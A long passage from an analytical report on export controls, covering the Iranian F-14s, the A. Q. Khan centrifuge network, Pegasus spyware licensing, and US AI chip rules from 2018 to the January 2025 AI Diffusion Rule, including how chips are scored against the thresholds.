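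Some buyers did turn to foreign suppliers, though the number is disputed. By the industry's figures, the American share of satellite-making revenue fell from over 60 percent in the late 1990s to nearer 40 percent in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers blamed the export-control law. But the telecommunications crash cut orders at about the same time, and European manufacturers had been merging and improving for unrelated reasons. Companies around the world also order only a few dozen large communications satellites in a good year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares a lot. The law clearly did some damage, but the full drop in the American share is an upper limit on how much.

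The clearest evidence is a satellite that the French company Alcatel designed without American parts that needed a munitions licence. A Chinese rocket launched one in 2005. Congress let the President relax the controls in early 2013, and control over exports of most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department the following year, but the ban on sending them to China stayed.

### Where control held

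CoCom's own record is the hardest to judge. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, outsiders found its technology in a woeful state, which McLoughlin and Fergusson take as evidence that the controls had worked. The controls may well have worked, but a planned economy could also have fallen behind for many other reasons.

Of the three commercial cases, supercomputers had the most favorable conditions for export controls, because the machines were large, few companies made them, and the Japanese government cooperated. The controls seem to have worked while those conditions lasted, apart from some smuggling. They became ineffective once buyers could assemble the same computing power from ordinary parts, so they only delayed access to it.

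Export controls could hardly contain encryption software, because a single copy abroad could be duplicated and shared. They did work on large companies, which could not risk prosecution and for years shipped products with weak encryption to foreign customers. This probably hurt ordinary users more than the spies and smugglers the government was targeting, since anyone determined to hide a message could download PGP.

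Washington was able to keep American satellites off Chinese rockets because it controlled both the satellites and many of the parts inside European models. But the restriction also gave competitors a reason to build satellites without American parts, and Alcatel had one in orbit about six years after the law took effect.

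## Sales that reached dangerous buyers, 1975–2026

Toshiba Machine sold to a country that the West already considered an opponent. Licensing officials have a harder job when the buyer is a friendly government that may fall, as with Iran's F-14 fighters; when a thief sells copied designs, as in the nuclear network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan; or when an approved customer uses a lawful purchase against its own critics, as with the Israeli spyware Pegasus.

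### Iran's F-14s

In 1974 the Shah of Iran, one of Washington's closest partners in the Middle East, ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, the US Navy's newest fighter. Soviet reconnaissance planes had been crossing Iran too high and fast for its jets to catch. The F-14 had a powerful radar and carried the Phoenix missile, which could hit a target more than 100 kilometres away. Grumman, which made the F-14, was losing money on it and badly needed the order. After Congress cut off a line of government credit, an Iranian state bank lent the company $75 million.

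Grumman had delivered 79 of the jets by the time of the revolution in early 1979. Senate staff had warned in a 1976 report that Iran could not fight a war with its new equipment without day-to-day American support. But the report was about Iran's dependence, and officials gave much less thought to what would happen if the government fell. In August 1978, five months before the Shah fled, the CIA assessed that Iran was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation.

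Iran's dependence on American support now worked in Washington's favour. American technicians went home, the supply of parts stopped, and Iranian mechanics stripped some F-14s to keep others flying. During the war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, Western analysts often estimated that only ten or twenty could fly, though researchers who later interviewed Iranian pilots thought the number was considerably higher. Even a few working jets were useful. An Iranian F-14 shot down an Iraqi helicopter in September 1980, about two weeks before the full invasion, and crews also used the radar to guide other aircraft. American officials worried most that the Soviet Union would get the Phoenix missile, but nobody has publicly established that it did.

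The embargo needed constant policing. In 1985 federal agents were pursuing smugglers who obtained F-14 parts from US Navy stores. That year Robert Jackson, a petty officer who had served on the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, gave a House subcommittee 2,000 pages of Navy documents as evidence of fraud. In 2007 the Pentagon stopped selling surplus F-14 parts after reporters found that middlemen for Iran and other countries were exploiting its sales. The Navy then paid contractors to shred retired jets. Iranian workshops had meanwhile learned to make many parts. The embargo limited what Iran could do with its fighters for decades, but some kept flying. A seller whose software had been copied would not have even this limited control.

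### The Khan network

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to concentrate the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. Thousands of them connected can make fuel for power stations or, if they run for longer, material for bombs. In the 1970s the best designs in Western Europe belonged to URENCO, a company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany.

Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO from 1972 and helped translate German centrifuge documents. His colleague Frits Veerman, a photographer, saw sensitive papers at Khan's home, warned their employer, and lost his job. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of URENCO's suppliers, which was perhaps as valuable. A Dutch court convicted him in absentia in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not properly delivered the summons. By then Khan's laboratory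 at Kahuta was enriching uranium, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

No one would sell Pakistan a centrifuge plant, so its agents bought the parts separately. A Dutch firm supplied thousands of hardened steel tubes. Swiss companies sold vacuum valves and equipment for turning uranium into gas. A British subsidiary of the American company Emerson supplied inverters, which control the speed of electric motors and are also used in textile mills. Britain restricted inverters only after a member of parliament asked about the sale in 1978. Many of these suppliers broke no law, because export controls covered complete centrifuges and parts specially designed for them, but not unfinished tubes or general-purpose valves.

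From about 1987 the network also sold what it had learned. Iran bought drawings and some components, and in the mid-1990s it paid roughly $3 million for more. Libya ordered an enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges and also received a bomb design, in a deal usually estimated at around $100 million. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's president when the network was exposed. Copying the drawings cost the network almost nothing, so it kept nearly all the money from each additional customer as profit.

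The Libyan order was too large for Khan's laboratory to fill from its own stock, so the network divided the work among several countries. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, machined aluminium parts under a Swiss engineer's supervision. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electronics, a South African firm built pipework, and a trading company in Dubai handled the shipping. Scomi denied wrongdoing and said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. That is believable of its machinists, since people who see drawings for a few metal cylinders have little reason to think of uranium.

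In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the cargo ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where inspectors found Malaysian centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December and handed over documents that exposed much of the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him almost immediately.

Officials who license single parts could hardly have caught this, because each would have seen at most an application to send one harmless item to one plausible buyer. Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law until 2010. Many Western countries already had *catch-all* controls, which require a licence for any item that the exporter knows will go into a weapon, but these don't work when the exporter doesn't know. (The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres has the same weakness.) Intelligence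 services could connect the separate sales, but they also had a reason to wait. The CIA had a source inside the network for several years before the seizure, and deliveries continued while it learned more. The seizure ended Libya's programme, but Iran already had the network's drawings and was running its own centrifuges.

### Spyware sold under licence

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone and lets the operator read its messages, track its location and listen through its microphone. Early versions needed the target to tap a link, but later "zero-click" versions exploit flaws in the phone's software and need no action from the target. NSO sells only to governments, and each export needs a licence from Israel's Defence Ministry.

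Chin-Rothmann writes in *Cyber Mercenaries* that the ministry has used these licences as a diplomatic tool. It approved sales to the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which recognised Israel in the Abraham Accords of 2020, and blocked sales to Ukraine from at least 2019 because Israel wanted to stay on good terms with Russia.

Saudi Arabia became an NSO customer in 2017, in a deal worth $55 million according to The Jerusalem Post. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in *Stopping the Press* that a Pegasus operator linked to Saudi Arabia targeted Saudi dissidents, a New York Times journalist and an Amnesty International employee in 2018. In October of that year, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. NSO cancelled its Saudi contracts. However, Bergman and Mazzetti (2021) reported in the New York Times article *Israel* that the Israeli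 government secretly authorised several surveillance companies to work for the kingdom even after the killing. Chin-Rothmann adds that Israel's Defence Ministry pressed NSO to restore the service in 2019.

When the Saudi licence later expired, the ministry refused to renew it, citing abuse. NSO could no longer maintain the software, and the Saudi systems began to crash, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Crown Prince Phoned Netanyahu to Renew NSO License* (2022), which draws on a New York Times investigation. The crown prince telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, and got the licence renewed. The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom’s NSO spyware license* reports the investigation's finding that Saudi Arabia opened its airspace to Israeli flights in return, a claim Netanyahu called a complete lie. In summarising the investigation, The Jerusalem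 Post puts the renewal before the Abraham Accords, while Ynet's *NYT: Netanyahu helped Saudi renew NSO spyware license* puts the ministry's refusal about a month after them, so it is hard to tell what part the licence played in the accords.

Withholding updates is the software trade's nearest equivalent to withholding parts for a jet. Pegasus relies on flaws that Apple and Google keep repairing, so it soon stops working without updates. Israel could therefore stop a customer much faster than Washington could with the F-14s. It cut the customer off, then relented when the customer's ruler asked.

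Saudi Arabia was one of many governments accused of misuse. In 2021 a group of news organisations studied a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers, focusing on clusters in ten countries, including Hungary, India, Mexico and Rwanda. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Citizen Lab had evidence that all ten had been NSO clients. A number's presence on the list did not prove that the phone had been hacked, but Amnesty's technicians found traces of Pegasus on 37 of the 67 listed phones they examined. In Spain, operators targeted at least 63 Catalan politicians, activists and journalists. Chin-Rothmann notes that the Spanish government is presumed responsible but has not confirmed whom it targeted.

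In late 2026, Otto (2026) reported in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* that someone had infected the phone of the University of Belgrade's rector with Pegasus that year. The rector had backed student protests against the Serbian government. In December, Polish prosecutors charged nine people over the previous government's use of Pegasus, Starks (2026) reported in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*.

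### Trying to control intrusion tools

In December 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, tried to deal with this trade by adding controls related to "intrusion software" to their lists. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a traveller carrying an infected phone across a border could then have counted as an exporter.

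When BIS proposed rules to implement this in 2015, security researchers objected that the part about technology covered their own work. Researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it and sending the code to the software's maker. Under the proposal, they might need a licence to send it to a maker in another country. Under the rules on deemed exports, an American company might also need a licence before its engineers could discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. Attackers could be using the flaw while researchers and companies waited for licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

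The researchers had a good case, and they largely won. BIS shelved its proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted work on disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rules followed in 2021. Even perfectly drafted controls would have done little about Pegasus, because Israel already required licences for it and kept granting them.

Criminals can also get a company's tools through theft. In 2015 an intruder stole the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian rival, and put them online. The files included evidence of sales to Sudan, as well as working attack code that criminals added to their own tools within days. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence in 2016, when the code was already public.

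In November 2021 the United States put NSO and a smaller Israeli company, Candiru, on its *Entity List* of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the two companies had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. The listing covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and officials refuse licence applications by default. NSO could no longer freely buy the American phones and computers that it searches for flaws. In March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a security risk or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments.

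Israeli officials had made the foreign-availability argument, saying that weakening their companies would hand the market to Russia or China. Buyers did have other suppliers, but the best-known alternatives to Pegasus came from Intellexa, which had companies in several European countries, and Paragon, which is also Israeli. Western researchers may be better at finding Western products, but the public evidence suggests that the United States and its allies could have closed off much of this supply themselves. The people behind these companies are harder to control. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) reports that NSO's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, moved into AI after the blacklisting and stayed involved in ventures with old colleagues.

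Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to set common standards for the whole commercial hacking trade. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) asks governments to license each export for one named user and a defined lawful purpose, and to consider the risk of repression. It also asks them not to hinder legitimate security work, a concern researchers had raised in 2015. In November 2026 the organisers added guidelines under which companies should vet customers and halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that only 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines at a conference attended by 43 countries, and that the guidelines carry no penalties.

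Campaigners had wanted the guidelines to go further, and Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, quotes a lawyer at the rights group Access Now who had pressed for mandatory technical kill switches. Lawfare raises the concern that a process built around "responsible use" might help the tools spread or push the trade underground.

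### Where the market stands in 2026

*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other participants in the spyware business across 42 countries. British officials have estimated that the commercial hacking sector doubles every ten years, according to ITPro's *UK leads international efforts to tackle 'hackers for hire'*. That is growth of about 7 percent a year.

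American policy has become harder to interpret. In May 2025 officials said the Trump administration would keep NSO on the Entity List and Biden's executive order in place (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The law firm Miller Chevalier found no additions to or removals from the list in the first half of 2026. But in 2025 the immigration service revived a contract with Paragon, and in December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, which The Record called a stark reversal of Biden's approach.

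NSO is also becoming an American company. A group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds has bought it, and David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became chairman in late 2025. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) counts at least $7.6 million in American lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, and suggests that an American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, since the list covers only foreign companies.

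WhatsApp won a court order barring NSO from targeting its users, but the judge cut the jury's punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

### The sellers' defence

| | Iran's F-14s | Khan network | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer got | Fighters and missiles that needed American parts | Designs, components and help in building a plant | A hacking system that needed constant updates |
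| Who profited | Grumman and its suppliers | Khan's associates and engineering firms | NSO and its investors; Israel gained diplomatically |
| Early warning | Senate report on Iran's dependence (1976) | Veerman's warning in the 1970s | Researchers' findings from 2016 |
| What stopped the trade | Revolution, then embargo | The 2003 seizure and Libya's disclosures | Nothing so far, though the blacklisting hurt NSO's finances |

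In all three cases someone gave a warning, but the people best placed to act on it had reasons not to. The US government wanted the Shah as an ally, Khan's employer found him useful as a translator, and Israel wanted better relations with Gulf states.

The sellers would answer that they obeyed the law and that their products did much good. Grumman's defence is the simplest, since the US government approved the sale and the Shah was a legitimate buyer. Some of Khan's suppliers could offer a similar defence, but others had dealt with him for decades and must have known what they were selling.

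NSO has the most substantial defence, which is that police need some way to read the encrypted phones that criminals and terrorists use. Pegasus helped Mexico catch the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán and helped European investigators identify dozens of suspects in a child-abuse ring spanning more than 40 countries, according to Hot Air's *The battle for the world's most powerful cyberweapon* (2022), which reposts a New York Times Magazine article. When the United States blacklisted NSO, the company replied that its technology supported American security "by preventing terrorism and crime", as OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021) reports. These benefits count towards B in the decision rule, and a ban on all such tools would give them up.

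NSO also cites business it has refused. Chin-Rothmann reports that it turned down about $300 million in new sales, or 15 percent of new revenue, in the year to April 2021. That implies about $2 billion in new revenue, but its entire 2020 revenue was $243 million, so the figures must refer to possible deals, many of which might never have happened. In 2021 NSO claimed to have disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, at a cost of $100 million. Its 2025 transparency report leaves out such details, according to Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism*.

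NSO's claim that its customers were lawful has held up worst. Israel had approved them, which made them lawful in one sense, but approval didn't establish whom they would spy on. Their abuses often involved no diversion in the usual sense, because the software stayed with the agency that had bought it. After Jamal Khashoggi was murdered, NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio went on American television to deny any involvement. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* quotes him as saying that the company "had nothing to do with this horrible murder". He also insisted that nobody had used its technology on Khashoggi or his relatives. Citizen Lab later found that someone, most likely working for the UAE, had targeted the phone of Khashoggi's wife with Pegasus in the months before the killing. This contradicts what Hulio said about the family, though it doesn't prove that the spyware helped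 the killers.

NSO says that it cannot see whom its customers target, and that it ends contracts when it learns of abuse. If so, it has to wait for journalists and researchers to find the victims. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, alleged in December 2026 that NSO had full access to the data the previous government collected. Amnesty, citing leaked company documents, makes the narrower claim that NSO runs the delivery infrastructure and monitors customers' systems. NSO has long denied having any access to the data its customers collect. If Tusk is right, the company could have seen the abuse and stopped it much sooner.

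Nobody outside these governments can say how the successes compare with the abuses. A European Parliament inquiry found at least 22 Pegasus customers in 14 EU countries, but national governments answered few or none of its questions. Chin-Rothmann proposes that governments publish how many people they target each year and what share of them prosecutors later charge. Those figures would directly test NSO's defence that Pegasus helps fight crime, and if that defence is as strong as NSO says, its customers should want to publish them.

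## The first controls on AI chips, 2018 to January 2025

Israel approved Pegasus customers one at a time but could not tell how each would use the software. When American officials considered export controls on AI, they first had to decide which products to put on the control list.

### The 2018 Act and its first AI control

BIS now works under the Export Control Reform Act of August 2018. Section 1758 (*Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* in the U.S. Code) requires the President to run a regular process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security". Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether a control would hold back its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. They must also give the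 public notice and a chance to comment. The Act defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational", as Hogan Lovells' *Export control reform 2.0* (2018) notes.

The mandate was partly a compromise. Congress was also rewriting the rules on foreign investment, and an early draft would have let the committee that screens foreign purchases of American companies review some of those companies' technology deals abroad. Businesses objected, and Congress gave that job to export-control officials instead. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that Section 1758 essentially wrote into law a procedure that BIS had used since 2012 for items that were not on any existing list.

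In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public to help identify emerging technologies (MassPoint PLLC, 2018). Its list of candidates included AI, with speech recognition and computer vision among the examples. Ordinary phones already had both, and companies warned that such broad controls would mostly lose them customers.

The first control on AI software, in January 2020, covered only programs for training a neural network to find objects in satellite pictures and three-dimensional scans. The Federal Register's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence only if a program did four things: let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, on screen; even out differences in size, colour and rotation between the examples; train the network on them; and use the network to find the object in other images.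 A program without the point-and-click interface would not have needed a licence under this rule.

The rule applied to every country except Canada and was set to last a year, during which Washington planned to propose the same control to its Wassenaar partners. BIS later extended it to January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). Lawyers disagreed about whether the rule belonged to the new emerging-technology programme. Burke, Jalinous and colleagues (2020), in *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First Emerging Technology Control*, treated it as the programme's first result, while Hogan Lovells, in *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), saw no direct tie. BIS had in fact used the 2012 procedure, which let it act at once and take comments afterwards.

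### Why chips were easier to control

Software was a poor target for export controls for the same reasons that encryption had been. But AI chips are physical objects that an exporter can count, and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. By 2022 Nvidia designed most of the chips used to train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depended on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chipmakers used American software and equipment to produce almost every advanced chip, so the US government could claim authority over chips made abroad through its *foreign direct product rules*, which treat certain goods made with American technology as if they were American exports.

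AI chips also looked harder to replace with ordinary parts than 1990s supercomputers had been, because training a large model requires fast links between chips as well as a lot of computation.

Before 2022, BIS mostly controlled computing exports to China by restricting sales to specific buyers it considered dangerous. In 2015, for example, it put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List because it believed their machines were helping nuclear weapons research. Intel could no longer supply chips to upgrade one of those machines, then the world's fastest. The following year, China unveiled a faster one built with Chinese processors. The restriction may have sped up that work, although China had started designing its own processors long before.

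### "As large of a lead as possible"

On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out a more ambitious aim for export controls. American policy had been to keep a "relative" advantage in certain key technologies, on a "sliding scale" that required staying only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said this was no longer enough and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational fields, including the most capable processors and memory.

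The commercial case for the sliding scale was that American firms could sell older products to a rival, spend the revenue on newer ones, and leave the rival with less reason to build its own. The scale resembled the supercomputer policy of the 1990s, which raised its speed limits over time. Sullivan's approach kept the limit fixed, so as chips improved, the gap between what Americans could use and what China could buy would grow every year.

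Sullivan pointed to the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He thought export controls could harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time, as well as prevent particular transfers. But he did not say how large a lead the United States needed, which left no obvious way to decide that a civilian sale was harmless.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new rules three weeks later, on October 7. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) connects them directly to the speech, but the official reasons were narrower. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argues that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor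 its citizens. It does not list general economic growth among the harms.

The rule's discussion of *military-civil fusion*, China's policy of sharing technology between its companies and its armed forces, connects the two accounts. Controls on military users work only if exporters can recognise those users, and BIS thought this policy made them much harder to recognise. It therefore required a licence for advanced chips going to anyone in China and said it would refuse most applications. A Chinese hospital would need a licence for the same chips as a weapons laboratory. This is a reasonable response to exporters' difficulty in identifying military users, though it restricts every civilian buyer as well.

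The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred *US persons*, meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting the production of those chips in China without a licence. An American engineer in Shanghai might therefore have to stop servicing a Dutch chipmaking machine. But the new licence requirement for advanced chips did not cover deemed exports, so American companies could keep employing Chinese chip designers under the existing rules.

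BIS did not use Section 1758, the part of the 2018 Act written for this kind of technology. Because of the "urgent need" to counter China, it avoided the notice and comment period that the section required and asked for comments after the controls had taken effect.

### Measuring a chip

The October 2022 rule caught a chip that passed two tests. The first measured its computing power:

**score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation**

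The threshold was 4,800. A later rule named the score *total processing performance*, or TPP. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for both. In the rule's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits scores 4,800 either way. If the scores differ, the highest counts.

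Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its leading chip from 2020, gives 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The newer H100 reaches about 989 trillion, for a score of about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. The rule ignores these.)

The second test was how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed. A chip that fell short on either test needed no licence under this entry. Nvidia used this gap almost at once. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with similarly slowed links, followed in 2023.

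| Chip | Trillions of operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP per mm² of chip | Licence for China, Oct 2022 rule | Licence for China, Oct 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

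The A800 and H800 kept all the computing power that mattered for AI. Their links to other chips were slower, but engineers could make up for much of the lost speed by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap by replacing the original definition with two simpler categories of chip. It dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence.

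That still left an obvious way around the rule. Suppose that Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips. Each would score about 3,960, safely below the limit, and a Chinese buyer could simply buy four times as many. BIS therefore added a second measure:

**performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 / 814, or about 19.4. A quarter of the chip would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, a density of 5.92 or more now triggered the strict control once the TPP reached 1,600. A designer could lower the density by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but each chip would cost more. Only silicon made with fairly modern processes counts towards the area, so a company cannot lower the density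 by padding a chip with cheap, older circuits.

The lower category covered data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could send some of these chips to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, unless BIS objected.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 limit, and its density is about 2.9, below 3.2, assuming the same area as the H100. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, which makes it a poor choice for training large models. But the formulas did not include memory bandwidth, and the H20 can read about 4 terabytes of data per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly while generating an answer, so the H20 was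 rather good at running trained models. This became more important in late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer.

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of this fast memory to China when it was sold separately. This hurt Chinese chipmakers, but the H20 stayed on sale. Nvidia had by then announced the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 by the same calculation, roughly 15 times the H20's. The fixed limit was doing what Sullivan had wanted, at least for individual chips sold legally.

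### The companies and the allies

Nvidia learned in August 2022 that controls were coming, when BIS sent it an is-informed letter covering the A100 and H100. It warned investors that about $400 million of sales in one quarter was at risk. Its redesigned chips were lawful but annoyed the officials who had written the limits. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and let China do AI, she would control it the next day.

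By Nvidia's own accounts, its revenue from China and Hong Kong rose despite the controls, from about $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew even faster. Nvidia would surely have sold more without the rules, but sales from the AI boom elsewhere funded its research. Makers of chipmaking equipment initially had no such boom to offset lost sales. Lam Research, one of the largest American ones, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023.

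Those companies also complained that foreign competitors could take the business. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes many of the same kinds of machines, and ASML could still sell China older lithography equipment that can make fairly advanced chips. Washington imposed the October 2022 rule unilaterally but promised to replace it if the allies adopted a shared control. It had leverage because much of the foreign equipment contained American parts, but using that leverage openly would have revived the resentments of the 1982 pipeline dispute.

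In early 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to introduce their own controls. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July. In September the Netherlands began to require them for its more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits by shining light through a layer of water. ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, had never been allowed to ship its most advanced models to China. Neither government named China in its new rules.

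The delay gave Chinese factories most of a year to stock up, and the Dutch rules left older machines on sale even longer. In the first quarter of 2024, China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's sales of new systems. By the time the allies had closed off much of the foreign supply that the American companies complained about, many of the machines were already in China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024 the controls covered China fairly thoroughly, along with Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere and a few dozen other countries. Officials had begun to worry about the rest of the world, where smugglers could buy chips and Chinese companies could rent computing power. AI companies also wanted to build data centres wherever electricity was cheap and governments offered money. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, warns that such places "may not always be reliably aligned"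 with American priorities and are hard to insulate from Beijing. If the most powerful data centres ended up in the Gulf, they could be used against the United States after a change of government or alliance.

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world but exempted or favoured most lawful buyers. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Sullivan saying the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sorts the destinations into three tiers.

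| Tier | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence needed for companies based in this tier | No licence needed for companies based in this tier |
| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | Licences usually granted up to a national cap, then refused | Local companies normally refused; first-tier companies could keep weights there under security rules |
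| China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Normally refused | Normally refused |

The rule capped each middle-tier country at a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to its text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws. That is about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses the figure of 50,000 chips. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the cap.

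Approved operators had separate allowances, which made these caps less rigid. A company from the middle tier that met strict conditions could install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in any one country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 by 2027. American and allied companies could get a single approval to build almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power within the first tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home. An American cloud company with a million H100s, for example, could place up to 70,000 in Brazil, and these would not count toward Brazil's national cap.

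In return, operators had to follow unusually detailed security rules, which banned windows in server rooms, required guards or alarms with a 15-minute response time, and excluded staff who had worked for the Chinese government. They also had to remove advanced Chinese AI chips from their supply chains. The rule therefore also served a commercial purpose, because a Gulf company that wanted a large supply of Nvidia chips would have to give up Huawei's.

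BIS also put AI models on the control list for the first time. A new classification, *4E091*, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. At a realistic 40 percent of its top speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 50,000 of them would need roughly 58 days to reach that total. BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to define in law.

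Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models no more capable than the best open one, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations. The limit could therefore rise whenever somebody released a stronger open model. This built foreign availability into the definition, since a powerful open Chinese release could remove American controls on comparable American models.

The rule also allowed operators to let customers query a controlled model through hosted access, so its security conditions dealt mainly with the danger that somebody would copy the weights. Operators had to limit how quickly data could leave their systems, with extra protection for any connection through which a thief might extract the weights within six months. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the risk that advanced models could help people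 without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, or support large cyberattacks. A customer could attempt either through hosted access, where the protection would have to come from the provider's own safeguards.

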